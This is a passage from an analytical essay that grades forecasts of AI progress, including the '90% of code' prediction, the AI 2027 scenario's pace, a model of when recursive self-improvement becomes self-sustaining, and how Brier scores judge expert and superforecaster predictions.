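The survey's respondents were close on two of the five benchmarks and too low on two others, and they predicted only about half the actual revenue. The only thing they greatly overestimated was public concern. Some of them had seen OpenAI's o3 results, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, before they answered. Still, the results give little support to the claim that worried people exaggerate AI's near-term progress. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the results don't show whether short or long timelines are more likely.

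Another benchmark forecast is still open but already looks too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters, this time expecting faster progress than the experts, said 2028, and the public said 2037. METR's tracker put AI at just over three hours at that success rate in May 2026, 1.4 doublings short of eight. AI would reach eight hours in early 2027 if the task length doubles every seven months, or in autumn 2026 if it doubles every four.

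The same panel nonetheless expects artificial general intelligence late. If it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These answers are consistent if one thinks that AI can do very well on tests and still be far from doing most human work. The question asks when most panelists will agree that such AI exists, so the answers are partly forecasts of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the panel because of how it had presented a similar question.

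### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made the best-known company forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), on 10 March. He thought AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produces. On that reading he was plainly wrong, so his defenders narrow the claim to Anthropic's own code.

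The forecast that AI would write 90% of code had a deadline of September 2025. A month later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast had failed even on a charitable reading. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, wrote that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Fortune (2026). But in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so it was still not claiming 90% fourteen months after the speech. The 80% figure is better because it is a count of merged code, while Cherny was giving an impression on social media.

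Amodei's forecast was off on timing but not foolish. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who expected it to stay below a fifth would have missed by far more than he did. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post whose author had saved the quotation for a year to laugh at it, conceded that Amodei was wrong mainly in being too facile.

Even if Amodei had been right about the code, he would not have shown that research had sped up. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that this sped up the researchers by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. METR said even that might be too high, since AI may write wordier code than a person would, much of the extra code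 may be barely useful, and researchers may produce some of it because they enjoy working this way. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, it put the overall gain to its research "well short of" twofold.

OpenAI's forecast did better, by its own account. In October 2025 Sam Altman set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had one. The company meant a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the direction. Chan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that AI is rapidly automating research. But OpenAI set and defined the goal, measured the result and chose when to announce it. More than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the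 road to self-improving AI*. A company can also hit its own target by moving staff and computing power onto it, so its success is weaker evidence about the field than an outsider's accurate forecast would be.

Someone can at least check these claims, unlike Ursula von der Leyen's statement about human reasoning.

### Three-quarters speed

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It first found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen in about May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or about December 2027 at 75%.

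The scenario was never quite the group's central forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", according to The Independent, and gave his new estimate as around 2030. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, had called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". It turned out a quarter too fast, which is more accurate than Marcus claimed. The official report was further off in the other direction, as time horizons grew at least one and a half times as fast as it projected.

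But *AI 2027*'s authors have graded only the early part of the scenario, before AI automates coding. The 75% score therefore measures how fast AI is approaching the feedback loop that drives the rest of the scenario. It can't show whether the loop would work, and almost everything alarming in the scenario depends on it doing so.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the self-improvement loop directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. This is a stricter test than asking whether AI helps with research, because AI can make researchers more productive without each improvement leading to a bigger one.

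Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research, which corresponds to the ratio r in Chan and colleagues' model, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1.

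They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, multiplying a model's training compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural-log scale) has added about 6.5 points, which is the third quantity. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The second quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself at Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made research 15% more productive.

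The best available estimate of the real figure is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or 0.087 per point. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

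Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high because staff were estimating their own productivity and human labour is only one input to research. Using METR's range of 2.33 to 2.66 instead lowers the figure to 5% or 6%.

The gap would narrow if the return to research lies between 1.2 and 1.9, the range that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill. The threshold would then drop to between 13% and 8%, and a 9% gain would be enough if the threshold were at the low end. The 9% is also an average, so the recent gain could be higher. If the total gain had reached only 1.5-fold after the first ten points and then risen to fourfold over the last six, the average would be the same, but the recent gain would be 16% a point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the return is rising and don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.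 Their conclusion that it hasn't been crossed yet is reasonable but based on thin data, and the companies hold most of the data that would improve it.

Some of that data has come out. In Anthropic's tests of decisions about the next step in AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and a company wouldn't devote that much compute to agents it found useless.

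A real acceleration could also run out. Suppose that training a model involves two steps, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cuts that step's compute to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. Cutting it to a hundredth only brings the total to 50.5. Efficiency has then almost doubled and can't rise much further until AI learns to improve the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think AI is more likely to help with work that a computer can check easily, such as making a model run faster, than with designing a new kind of model.

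METR found that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but at this stage a temporary growth spurt would look the same as the start of an intelligence explosion. Even the top of METR's range is below the threefold acceleration in its 2025 pilot study, though that study measured effective compute instead of scores.

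The wider field shows less acceleration. The best score on Epoch AI's index has trended upward by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year, which is only slightly above the trend. The index did speed up once, around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and has risen steadily since. This steady growth is evidence against the view that an intelligence explosion has started. It is weaker evidence against one starting soon, because the index leaves out models that companies haven't released, and because AI's help may so far have only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

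Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* he read OpenAI's data on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the 100-fold rise in agents' share of compute has brought little benefit so far. It may also have been too early to see the benefit, since a model produced by better research over the summer would not have been public by then. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities would explain both the data he cites and the benchmarks. AI could improve very fast at tasks with checkable answers, including parts of AI research, but slowly at the messier work that fills most of a researcher's week.

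### What one outcome can settle

Superforecasters gave the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot an 8% chance of happening before 2029, and AI experts gave it 20%. The outcome alone may not show who was right.

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that the best AI model they tested scored 0.101 and that superforecasters still did better.

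| | 8% forecast | 20% forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acceleration happens | (1 − 0.08)² = 0.8464 | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.6400 | 20%, by 0.2064 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.08² = 0.0064 | 0.20² = 0.0400 | 8%, by 0.0336 |

If it happens, the experts win by a lot. If it doesn't, the superforecasters win by a little. Which forecast was the better one to make depends on p, the true probability of the event. The 8% forecast has the better expected score when

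p × 0.2064 < (1 − p) × 0.0336

which works out as p < 0.0336/0.24, or 14%. That is the midpoint between the two forecasts, as it always is with the Brier score. So if the true chance was 10%, the superforecasters made the better forecast even if the acceleration then happens. If it was 18%, the experts did, and yet the superforecasters would still score better more than four times out of five.

Nobody ever learns the event's true probability, so one outcome can only shift confidence in the two groups. The experts put the probability at 20% and the superforecasters at 8%. If the event happens, that favours the experts by 0.20/0.08, or 2.5 to 1, and someone who began by trusting both groups equally would end up 71% confident in the experts. If it doesn't, that favours the superforecasters by 0.92/0.80, or 1.15 to 1, and the same person would end up 53% confident in the superforecasters. The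 second shift is small because both groups expected the event not to happen. Even if ten separate events of this kind all failed to happen, that would favour the superforecasters by only about 4 to 1.

Small sets of questions mislead in the same way. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risk in several areas. Three of those questions resolved, all as yes, and the median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three answers that all depend on one company's judgement don't show that the forecasters were ignorant.

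The four AI results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts much more strongly, by about 65 to 1 if the probabilities that each group gave them are multiplied. That ratio overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent. All four came from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. That surprise is a good reason to raise low forecasts of AI test scores, but a weaker reason to raise forecasts of takeoff, which depend on things that the four tests didn't measure.

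The next round of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, and if he has not, it would favour the superforecasters' by about 1.09 to 1.
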